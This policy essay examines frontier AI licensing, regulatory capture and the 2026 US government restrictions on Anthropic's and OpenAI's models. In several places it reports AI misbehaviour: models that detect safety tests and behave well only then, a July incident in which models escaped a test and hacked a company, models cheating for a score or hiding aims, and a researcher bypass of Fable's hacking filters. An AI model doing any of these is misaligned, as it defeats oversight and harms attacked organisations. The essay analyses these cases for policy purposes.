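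Suppose one new model in ten would behave dangerously in real use, and a safety test catches 80% of the dangerous models and passes every safe one. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. But if dangerous models detect that they are being tested 95% of the time, and behave well whenever they do, the test catches only 4% of them. A model that passes then has a 9.6% chance of being dangerous, only slightly below the 10% chance before testing.

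### Biological weapons

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers research up to December 2025, describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at working out why virology experiments had gone wrong. In another study, researchers used an AI model to generate a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon.

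It is much less clear whether a novice could use this help. Studies have compared how people perform on harmless stand-in tasks with and without an AI model. Most of the early ones were small and found little or no effect, but a more recent one found that models without safeguards helped substantially. No one can test the real tasks, because doing so would be illegal and publishing the results would be dangerous.

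*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest trial so far, in which 153 novices in a physical laboratory attempted tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic code. Only 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from AI, and today's models are far more capable than the ones it used.

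The International AI Safety Report cites a survey of 375 AI tools for biology that found that only 3% had any safeguards. Developers typically train these specialised tools with far less than 10^26 operations, so a licence for frontier models would not cover them.

### What forecasters expect

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in the 2023 post *My views on "doom"*. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Christiano warned that training rewards models for what people can measure rather than what people want, and that some models might learn to seek power because it helps them score well. The July incident closely fits the first half of that warning, but it is much weaker evidence that models that cheat for a score would go on to take control from people.

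Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, rejects that step. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S.", because language models could not really reason, plan or understand the physical world. His claim about planning has held up poorly, since the models in July pursued a goal for days and divided up the work. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, make an objection that has held up better. They argue that insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there are no past AI takeovers to count, so a stated probability of extinction is little more than a feeling expressed as a number.

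Surveys don't justify confidence that AI will be catastrophic or that it won't. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) asked 2,778 researchers about the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, gave a median of 0.38%. They had also given AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. This suggests that they underestimated how fast AI would improve, though they may not have underestimated the risk of extinction.

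### Which tool suits which harm

Shavell's tests favour different tools for different dangers.

| Harm | How often | Can victims trace it to a developer? | Could the developer pay? | Best-suited tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes a test and hacks a company | Several cases in 2026 | Usually, from its logs | Yes | Liability |
| Criminals attack with an open-weight model | Increasingly often | Rarely | Usually | Better defences, and testing before the weights are published |
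| A man-made epidemic | Very rare | Doubtful | No | Prevention |
| A model hides its aims until nobody can stop it | Never so far | Too late to matter | No | Strict limits, or none if the risk is tiny |

The case for licensing looks strongest for cyberattacks, because testers can measure that danger best. But open-weight models now trail closed ones on cyber tasks by only four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap holds, keeping a closed model off the market gives defenders a few extra months, unless the rules also cover open-weight developers abroad.

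A licence also needs a threshold clear enough for test results to show whether a model has crossed it. Fortune (2026) reported that, after the July incident, experts disagreed about whether OpenAI's model had crossed the company's own red line, which mentions previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". In November OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" cyber rating but released it with safeguards. A regulator would therefore have to judge the safeguards as well as the model.

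The case for preventing epidemics doesn't depend on their being likely. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) asked biosecurity experts about the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once a model could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that increase means 1,200 more expected deaths a year. If a life is worth $10 million, the added expected loss is $12 billion a year, but a single epidemic would cost $1 trillion, fifty times what the developer in the earlier example could pay. The experts thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the risk back down to 0.4%. Supporters of licensing and of resilience can both cite this result, because it depends on measures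 that each group favours.

People disagree most about the risk of losing control of AI, because tests provide so little evidence about it. If a regulator believes a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a pass lowers that estimate only to 9.6%, it can't responsibly license the model. Strict limits then look like the only safe choice. A regulator that starts with an estimate of one in 10,000 learns just as little from the test but would readily approve the release. Better tests would bring the two estimates closer together, but a failed test that nobody trusts changes neither.

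### Findings that would change minds

Open-weight models should match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability between March and June 2027 if the present gap holds. If hospitals and power companies then suffer long outages, the case for testing models before anyone publishes their weights will be much stronger. If attacks multiply but do little more damage than before, those who prefer better defences to restrictions will have been right about hacking, the danger they discuss most. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would also be useful. If a third of novices with AI completed the work, instead of one in twenty, few people could still argue that the need for practical skill is a sufficient barrier.

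On loss of control, supporters of a ban should become more willing to accept licensing if auditors could reliably find hidden goals that another team had trained into a model, even when the model identified the situation as a likely test. Sceptics would find it hard to dismiss a case in which a model resisted shutdown during ordinary office work, when nobody had asked it to hack anything. Several years in which millions of AI agents worked without such an event ought to lower everyone's estimate of the risk, but some less than others. Scher and colleagues expect the worst failures only once AI systems are too capable for people to correct, so their theory also predicts a period without such events before then.

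## Whether companies would capture the regulator

Better evidence about frontier models will help only if officials act on it, and the companies they oversee will stand to gain or lose billions of dollars from their decisions. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts away from the public's interests and towards those of the regulated industry. Opponents of AI rules expect the largest developers to use a regulator against their smaller rivals, while many supporters expect those same developers to make the regulator too weak to stop anything.

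### Why an industry might want regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The article became the standard statement of regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used that phrase in it.

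Stigler gives the example of limits on oil imports, which cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He argued that it didn't ask for the cash because a subsidy attracts new companies, which take a share of it, whereas a rule that keeps newcomers out protects the gain. He therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new major carrier start since 1938. The number of licensed interstate road carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they carried grew enormously.

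Voters rarely stop such rules because each voter loses so little. The oil quotas cost the average American about $25 a year, too little to justify an evening studying oil policy, but refiners had a great deal of money at stake. Politicians need votes and money, and the industry can offer both. Stigler wrote that if a legislator turned down ten large industries, all ten would work to elect someone more willing to help them. Dickinson applies the theory to AI and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, partly because lawmakers depend on these companies for technical knowledge.

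Stigler's own statistics gave the theory mixed support. In the early 1930s, states allowed heavier trucks where railroads carried freight mostly over long distances and so faced less competition from them. He also tried to predict when each state would start licensing barbers, dentists and other occupations, but more than half of his estimates were too uncertain to mean much.

### What would count as proof

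Almost every rule benefits someone. In their edited book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) object that scholars have too often assumed that whoever benefited from a rule had captured the regulator. In 1927, for example, the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competition. Later writers called this capture, but two of the book's contributors found no evidence that the stations had applied improper pressure, and listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

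Carpenter and Moss say a claim of capture requires three things: a testable account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused much of the shift. They think the airline board is the case in American history that comes closest to meeting this standard, but they find the proof incomplete even there.

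They also treat capture as a matter of degree. The book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* by Moss and Carpenter, expresses this with a simple formula. If a rule has benefits B and costs K, and capture reduces its value by C, the public is left with

B − K − C.

Capture is weak if the resulting rule is still better than no rule, and strong if it is worse. Suppose a testing rule for AI models would prevent $10 billion of harm a year and cost $3 billion. If lobbyists win exemptions that allow $4 billion of that harm, the rule still has a net benefit of $3 billion a year, which would be lost if it were repealed. If the exemptions allow $8 billion, the public would be better off scrapping the rule or starting again with a new agency. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare.

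Stigler mostly described companies that wanted regulation to exclude competitors, which Moss and Carpenter call entry-barrier capture. In corrosive capture, companies weaken rules or stop officials from enforcing them. Moss and Carpenter think this is now much more common, because health, safety and environmental rules mostly cost companies money. Repealing a rule can cure entry-barrier capture, but in corrosive capture it gives companies more than the weaker rule they wanted.

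### A $30 million rule

Suppose a law's audits, security requirements and paperwork cost every AI developer $30 million a year. That would be 0.3% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but 30% for one that takes in $100 million, probably enough to close it. The larger company might even profit from the law. If it won all the smaller one's customers and kept 40% of the new revenue as profit, it would gain $40 million a year, $10 million more than the law cost it.

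A law can favor large companies over small ones even if it is worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and many smaller banks disappeared after Congress tightened banking rules in 2010.

California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, which changes the calculation.

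| Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 30% of revenue | None |
| $499 million | 6% | None |
| $501 million | 6% | 6% |
| $5 billion | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| $10 billion | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The threshold exempts the smallest companies, so the largest have no reason to support the law as a way to hurt smaller competitors. This fits Stigler's observation that small companies often have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8%.

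But the threshold creates a new problem for companies about to cross it. A developer with a 20% profit margin earns $100 million on revenue of $500 million. Once it crosses the line, it pays the $30 million and needs $650 million in revenue to earn $100 million again. It might stop growing or sell itself to a competitor. Legislators could avoid this by phasing the duties in as a company grows. A revenue threshold also exempts small companies that build dangerous models, and business customers can still insist on the same audits before they buy.

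Waiting for approval can hurt a smaller company even if the paperwork is cheap. A developer with several products can keep selling the others while officials examine its new model, but a developer with only one may have nothing to sell. That burden would fall on companies just above the threshold. But compliance costs are a minor obstacle for the few companies trying to build the most capable models, since $30 million in compliance costs would add only 3% to a $1 billion training run.

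### Expertise, hiring and lobbying

Regulators have to learn about frontier models, and the people who know most about them work for the developers. Officials may come to see the subject as the industry does, even if nobody bribes or threatens them. James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this cultural capture. Another contributor, Nolan McCarty, points out that even the most public-spirited regulator of a complicated industry may have to favour companies somewhat to get information from them. This can still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. American aviation regulators go further and let manufacturers' employees do some of the certification work.

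Outside experts may have ties to the industry as well. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites research finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for, or received money from, big technology companies. It also criticises an article calling for evidence-based AI policy, because five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had not disclosed their commercial affiliations. A legislator would want to know about such ties, even though they don't make an argument wrong.

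Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that large AI developers have also hired lobbyists who had helped write important AI policies as congressional staff. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason not to annoy the company, though taking one is weak evidence that the official favoured the company. Ball, for instance, was calling for more oversight of developers when he was about to join OpenAI.

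Lobbying is the easiest route to measure, because American law requires companies to disclose what they spend on it. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Meta spent $5.99 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million, Anthropic nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, its highest quarterly total. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of the year, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025.

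These figures are reliable but are weak evidence about capture. Meta's total includes lobbying on children's safety and privacy, and Anthropic's includes military procurement and health care. Companies also report which subjects they lobbied on but don't have to say whether they wanted stricter or weaker rules. Much of Anthropic's recent lobbying may have been self-defence, since the government had forced it to withdraw its most advanced models in June.

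### What the studies of AI companies found

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with experts from universities, government and civil society. They excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. In 15 of the interviews, experts said that companies influence which problems policymakers discuss and how they frame them. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews, companies' influence over academics in 10, and their control of information in 9.

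Most of the experts feared that this influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and one of those thought regulatory barriers irrelevant in an industry with billion-dollar training runs. Most also thought that companies had not yet captured American AI policy. The study shows how insiders thought influence worked, but the researchers gave them a list of possible methods to comment on, which may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews also predate all of the American laws on frontier models. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would have had trouble agreeing on Carpenter and Moss's first requirement, an account of the public interest.

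In 2026 another group of researchers looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. Seventy-five were Reuters stories from around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the other 25 came from a discussion forum where researchers had been sharing articles about capture. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same labels for 21 articles and had no label in common for 35. After settling their differences by discussion, they found at least one method of capture in 64 of the 75 Reuters stories.

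That may overstate the amount of capture, because the list of 27 methods included exaggerating what AI can do, complaining about unfair treatment and breaking existing laws. A company that violates a privacy law has not necessarily bent the law in its favour. The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters. The researchers say their results cannot show what effect any of this had on regulation.

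### Money in elections

Companies and their investors have also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The five companies in Axios's figures would take about two years to spend that much on federal lobbying at their rate in the second quarter of 2026.

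The fund's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. AI money also supported him. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which favours stronger safeguards, and an allied group paid for advertisements backing him.

This spending is good evidence of what the donors wanted, but the primary could not show whether voters cared about AI rules. Several other well-known candidates were running, and some of the advertisements against Bores attacked his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. The larger effect may be that other legislators quietly drop bills after seeing a colleague face a multimillion-dollar campaign, which would not appear in any disclosure form. The threat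 did not deter everyone, since Illinois enacted compulsory audits in July.

The RAISE Act itself is a better test, because it changed between the legislature's vote in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul's signature that December. Legislators had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After technology companies and investors lobbied against the bill, Hochul negotiated amendments that cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine fell from 0.3% of that revenue to 0.03%. Weak corrosive capture is a plausible explanation, because policy moved in the direction the industry had worked for. But Hochul also wanted the law to match California's, and President Trump had just ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. The public record doesn't establish how much of the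 change the lobbying caused.

### Sacks's charge against Amodei

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, used the term "regulatory capture" for Amodei's November plan for waiting periods and government power to block training, according to "AI leaders beg", a December 2026 Axios article. Sacks had made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Amodei replied at the time that the company had supported California's SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from its heaviest requirements.

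The charge of regulatory capture rests on a reasonable suspicion. A former congressional staff member interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own new models, and a law requiring outside evaluators and strong security would cost it less than it would cost a company starting from nothing. But a longer wait would also hold Anthropic back considerably, because a leading developer has the most to gain from using its newest model in research.

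By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Sacks's charge is a prediction, because Congress has not enacted the plan. They discuss a similar case from 1892, when the railroad lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president and advised against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railroads' views as it got older. Scholars quoted his letter for decades as proof that the railroads had captured the commission, although the letter showed only what one lawyer expected.

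The usual reply to Sacks is that AI companies have spent far more to prevent rules than to obtain them. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* judged that every American frontier developer opposed strong regulation to some degree, and that all except Anthropic wanted federal law to override state laws even if it did not adequately replace them. OpenAI later supported SB 3444, the proposed Illinois liability shield, and some supporters of regulation thought Anthropic's October draft bill was too weak.

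The evidence so far points more towards corrosive capture than towards a plot to exclude rivals. That could change once a licensing agency exists, because a company that opposes licensing now may defend it after getting a licence. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile companies stopped asking for changes to federal limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and concluded that they valued the cost as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could also explain why the rule survived.

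### Making capture harder

Auditors are less likely to please a company that cannot choose or dismiss them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Auditors hired by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories under it cut their pollution.

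Illinois, by contrast, will let AI developers choose and pay their auditors. The state could instead collect the fees and assign the auditors, though their tests for loss of control would be harder to recheck than measurements of chimney smoke. A regulator also needs secure funding, because companies can lobby Congress to cut its budget. If the covered developers had $100 billion in combined annual revenue, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year, as much as the June draft in Congress authorised for CAISI. The amount raised should not depend on how many models the agency approves.

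Hiring limits are harder to get right. Federal law already bars many senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave. A longer ban would make a job with a developer less tempting, but it would also discourage some of the few people who understand frontier models from joining the government. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest better pay and careers for regulators alongside stricter rules on conflicts of interest. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, writing in Carpenter and Moss's book, found that the Food and Drug Administration and two other health agencies were more independent than the federal firearms bureau, partly because they had built up their own scientific expertise. Congress can also avoid repeating what it did with the Atomic Energy Commission, which it made responsible for both promoting and regulating the nuclear industry.

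Published reasons let journalists, scientists and judges check a decision, and would make it harder for a president to favour a friendly company. Corrosive capture often consists of doing nothing, so the regulator should also have to explain why it did not act. If it took no action on a report that a model had escaped its test, for example, it would have to publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Two contributors to Carpenter and Moss's book similarly propose that the White House office that reviews federal regulations should also examine agencies' failures to act.

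With several auditors, a company would have to win over more than one. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that many private regulators with overlapping duties would probably resist capture better than a single public one, but its mathematical model does not test the claim. Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. But McCarty's argument implies that splitting a small number of experts among several organisations might leave each one more dependent on the companies for information. With about five frontier developers, two or three well-staffed auditors are probably better than ten weak ones.

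Under current law, a developer that loses a licence can usually sue, but someone who thinks the regulator has approved a dangerous model usually can't. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally may not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), it held that people who sue must show a concrete injury of their own. A regulator that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to approve models.

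Congress could reduce this imbalance by letting outsiders challenge approvals and failures to act, as it did for some pollution cases in the Clean Air Act. A hospital that attackers had hacked using an approved model could probably show the injury needed to sue, but a person worried about human extinction probably could not. State attorneys general might find it easier to sue, because the Supreme Court gave states some special consideration when it let Massachusetts sue over greenhouse gases in 2007. Congress would also have to stop large developers from using the same right to delay their rivals, for instance by barring competitors from suing or keeping an approval in force until a judge found a serious fault in it.

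## What happened when the US government held models back in 2026

A regulator can give in to pressure from politicians as well as from companies. In the summer of 2026 the United States had no licensing law for frontier models, yet for about four weeks federal officials decided who could use the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Supporters and opponents of licensing both cite the episode because it is the closest the country has come to licensing AI.

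### A voluntary review

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. The White House then drafted an executive order on testing such models. An early version would have given the government 90 days to review each model, but President Trump dropped that version after worrying that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, stopped opposing the order once the review period fell to 30 days.

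Trump signed the order on June 2, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials had 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners". Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing, and a later clause states that no one has the right to enforce the order in court.

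Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though many news reports described this as a 30-day wait before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners can have exclusive access to the model.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, while officials were still designing the review. Both used the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer filters and went to a small group of security partners.

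At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The letter required the company to get a licence before sending either model abroad or releasing it to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An internet address might suggest where someone was, but not their nationality. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone.

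Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted the letter. Its researchers had found a way around Fable's filters, and its chief executive told the government. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, June 12, 2026) that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that the model needed to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable.

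Anthropic's account is very different. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the technique was essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same problems and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that at least eight of them, including a Chinese model and its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an actual attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published no evidence against it, so outsiders could not check who was right.

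### OpenAI's turn

Two weeks later the White House intervened before a model's release for the first time. Its cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it offered the model to around 20 government-approved companies. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* to making this the normal process, saying it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks.

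On the same day, Lutnick let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. OpenAI got clearance for GPT-5.6 on July 7, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and released the model to the public on July 9.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| How the government acted | Export control order | Request, with no legal order |
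| When | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who could use it meanwhile | No customers | About 20 approved companies at first |
| How long the public waited | 19 days | 13 days |

To get two models back, Anthropic had to accept conditions. It trained a new filter against Amazon's technique and promised the government early access to important new models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's letter of June 30, which Alberto quotes in *Fable is Back*, also covers "future models" and lets the department restore the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or "should circumstances change".

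### A framework that nobody else can read

Officials finished the voluntary review framework at the start of August and showed it to several large companies at the White House on August 4, but decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Leaving out open-weight models makes the review easier to run, but an attacker who can't get a closed model can wait a few months for an open one.

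The government has classified both the tests of hacking ability and the score at which the framework covers a model, according to The Next Web. That is reasonable, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. But that reason doesn't apply to the rest of the framework, which is unclassified and still private. It is hard for a small developer to volunteer for a process it isn't allowed to read about, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies outside the briefing would stay out for this reason. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry also did not know who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* for the website Lawfare.

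### Was using a chatbot an export?

The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic with an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department can send these letters without first publishing a draft rule for comment (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). It had often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented, because it applied to foreign nationals everywhere.

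Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. The letter relied on two provisions. One concerns military intelligence users in a group of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, so it is a strange basis for ending a French student's access. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Neither provision settles whether using a model is an export. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. An engineer who gives a foreign colleague a controlled chip design is a clear case. But Fable's users see its answers but not its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it.

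The government could reply that access gradually gives the technology away, because foreign companies can distil Fable's answers into their own models. But the rule doesn't apply to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from it. Rozenshtein considers another argument, that an answer which helps someone build a cyberattack tool is itself controlled technology. That would justify blocking such answers, but to justify blocking every answer, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was in dispute. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, evidently because many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

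A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later. These legal questions did not arise with GPT-5.6, because OpenAI complied with a request and there was no order for a judge to examine.

### No standard and no hearing

Anthropic had no published standard to meet. The letter contained no details of the national security concern, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence. It had no hearing before the order took effect, and the government had no deadline for deciding whether to lift the order, so the company negotiated in private. The 2018 export control statute exempts the department's decisions from most ordinary court review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but such a case could easily take longer than the 18 days the controls lasted.

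*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026), from the Cato Institute, argues that this was worse than the "FDA for AI" that Cato opposes. Drug regulators can be slow and political, but they have to give technical reasons, and companies can appeal. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional on June 26 that even the administration did not seem to know what precautions it would accept for a model as capable as Mythos. Anthropic's tests support that view. If officials had a standard that Fable failed, GPT-5.5 should probably have failed it too, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with similar abilities.

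In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is less opposed to the power itself. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to a president making the decision alone and in secret. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president.

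The security case for acting quickly is stronger than many critics allow. A company that knew Anthropic well had warned officials, Anthropic had turned down a request to pause, and a delay could have been harmful if the warning was right. Anthropic had also spent months telling people how dangerous Mythos was. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, told critics of the order that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product as a munition (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

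This argument supports a brief halt while experts checked Amazon's report, but not barring Anthropic's foreign researchers from the model, since some of them might have been needed to fix it. It also gives little reason to keep Fable off the market once testers knew that older models could do the same things.

### Whether politics played a part

Anthropic was already fighting the administration when the June letter arrived. It had refused contract terms letting the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and a federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated after the June letter.

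The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later makes it less likely that the government was simply pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. OpenAI was on better terms with the White House and still had to hold its model back. But it kept about 20 customers for that model, while Anthropic lost all of its customers for Fable. The difference might be due to politics, Anthropic's refusal to pause, or Fable already being public, and two cases are too few to tell.

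Favouritism can do harm even if officials never intend it. A developer that suspects the government of punishing its critics has a reason to stop criticising. The Center for American Progress imagines the Republican National Committee, as a trusted partner, getting early access to a new model before an election while its Democratic counterpart has to wait. Nobody has reported such a case, but a secret framework would make one hard to detect. Just Security's article on the executive order expects the largest developers to benefit from such a system, because they can get a meeting at the White House and smaller ones can't. Within a day of the order, one law firm was advising clients to approach agencies about becoming trusted partners.

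### What the public got for the delay

Anthropic says the new filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If other models could do everything the technique made possible, blocking it did little to hinder attackers. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman said that OpenAI made many changes during its talks with officials. Outsiders can't judge how much safer GPT-5.6 became without knowing what those changes were. The government's promised access to future models may matter more than either company's changes.

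The delays gave defenders little time. If hospitals need a year to fix their software, 19 days is about 5% of the time they need. Gizmodo reported that security professionals also complained in a letter that the ban prevented American defenders from using the models. A review before release would not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, the most serious known incident of the summer, because the attack happened during an internal test.

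The commercial cost is just as hard to measure. If a new model earns most in its first six months, Anthropic lost about a tenth of that period. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, and it had confidentially filed to go public, so doubts about its next model could have cost it more than the lost sales. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. That seems plausible for a long or unpredictable series of delays, but there is no good evidence that customers moved to Chinese models in June.

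### What a statute would change

Export law distinguishes between people by nationality, so Americans as well as foreigners lost access to the model over a concern about one way around one filter. A licensing law could have avoided this by letting officials restrict a dangerous function, or limit the model to known customers, without checking anyone's nationality. Congress would still have to choose its deadlines carefully. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have required a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which Amazon's report might not have supported, but it would also have allowed a suspension more than twice as long as this one before a judge considered its merits.

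Any licensing system would face other problems. Regulators will sometimes have to act on an alarming report before anyone can check it. They also need to decide how serious a bypass must be to warrant action, because no developer knows how to make a model that nobody can trick. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale that scores a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's evidence is right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. A regulator could adopt the scale, though the companies would then have written part of the test for their own products.

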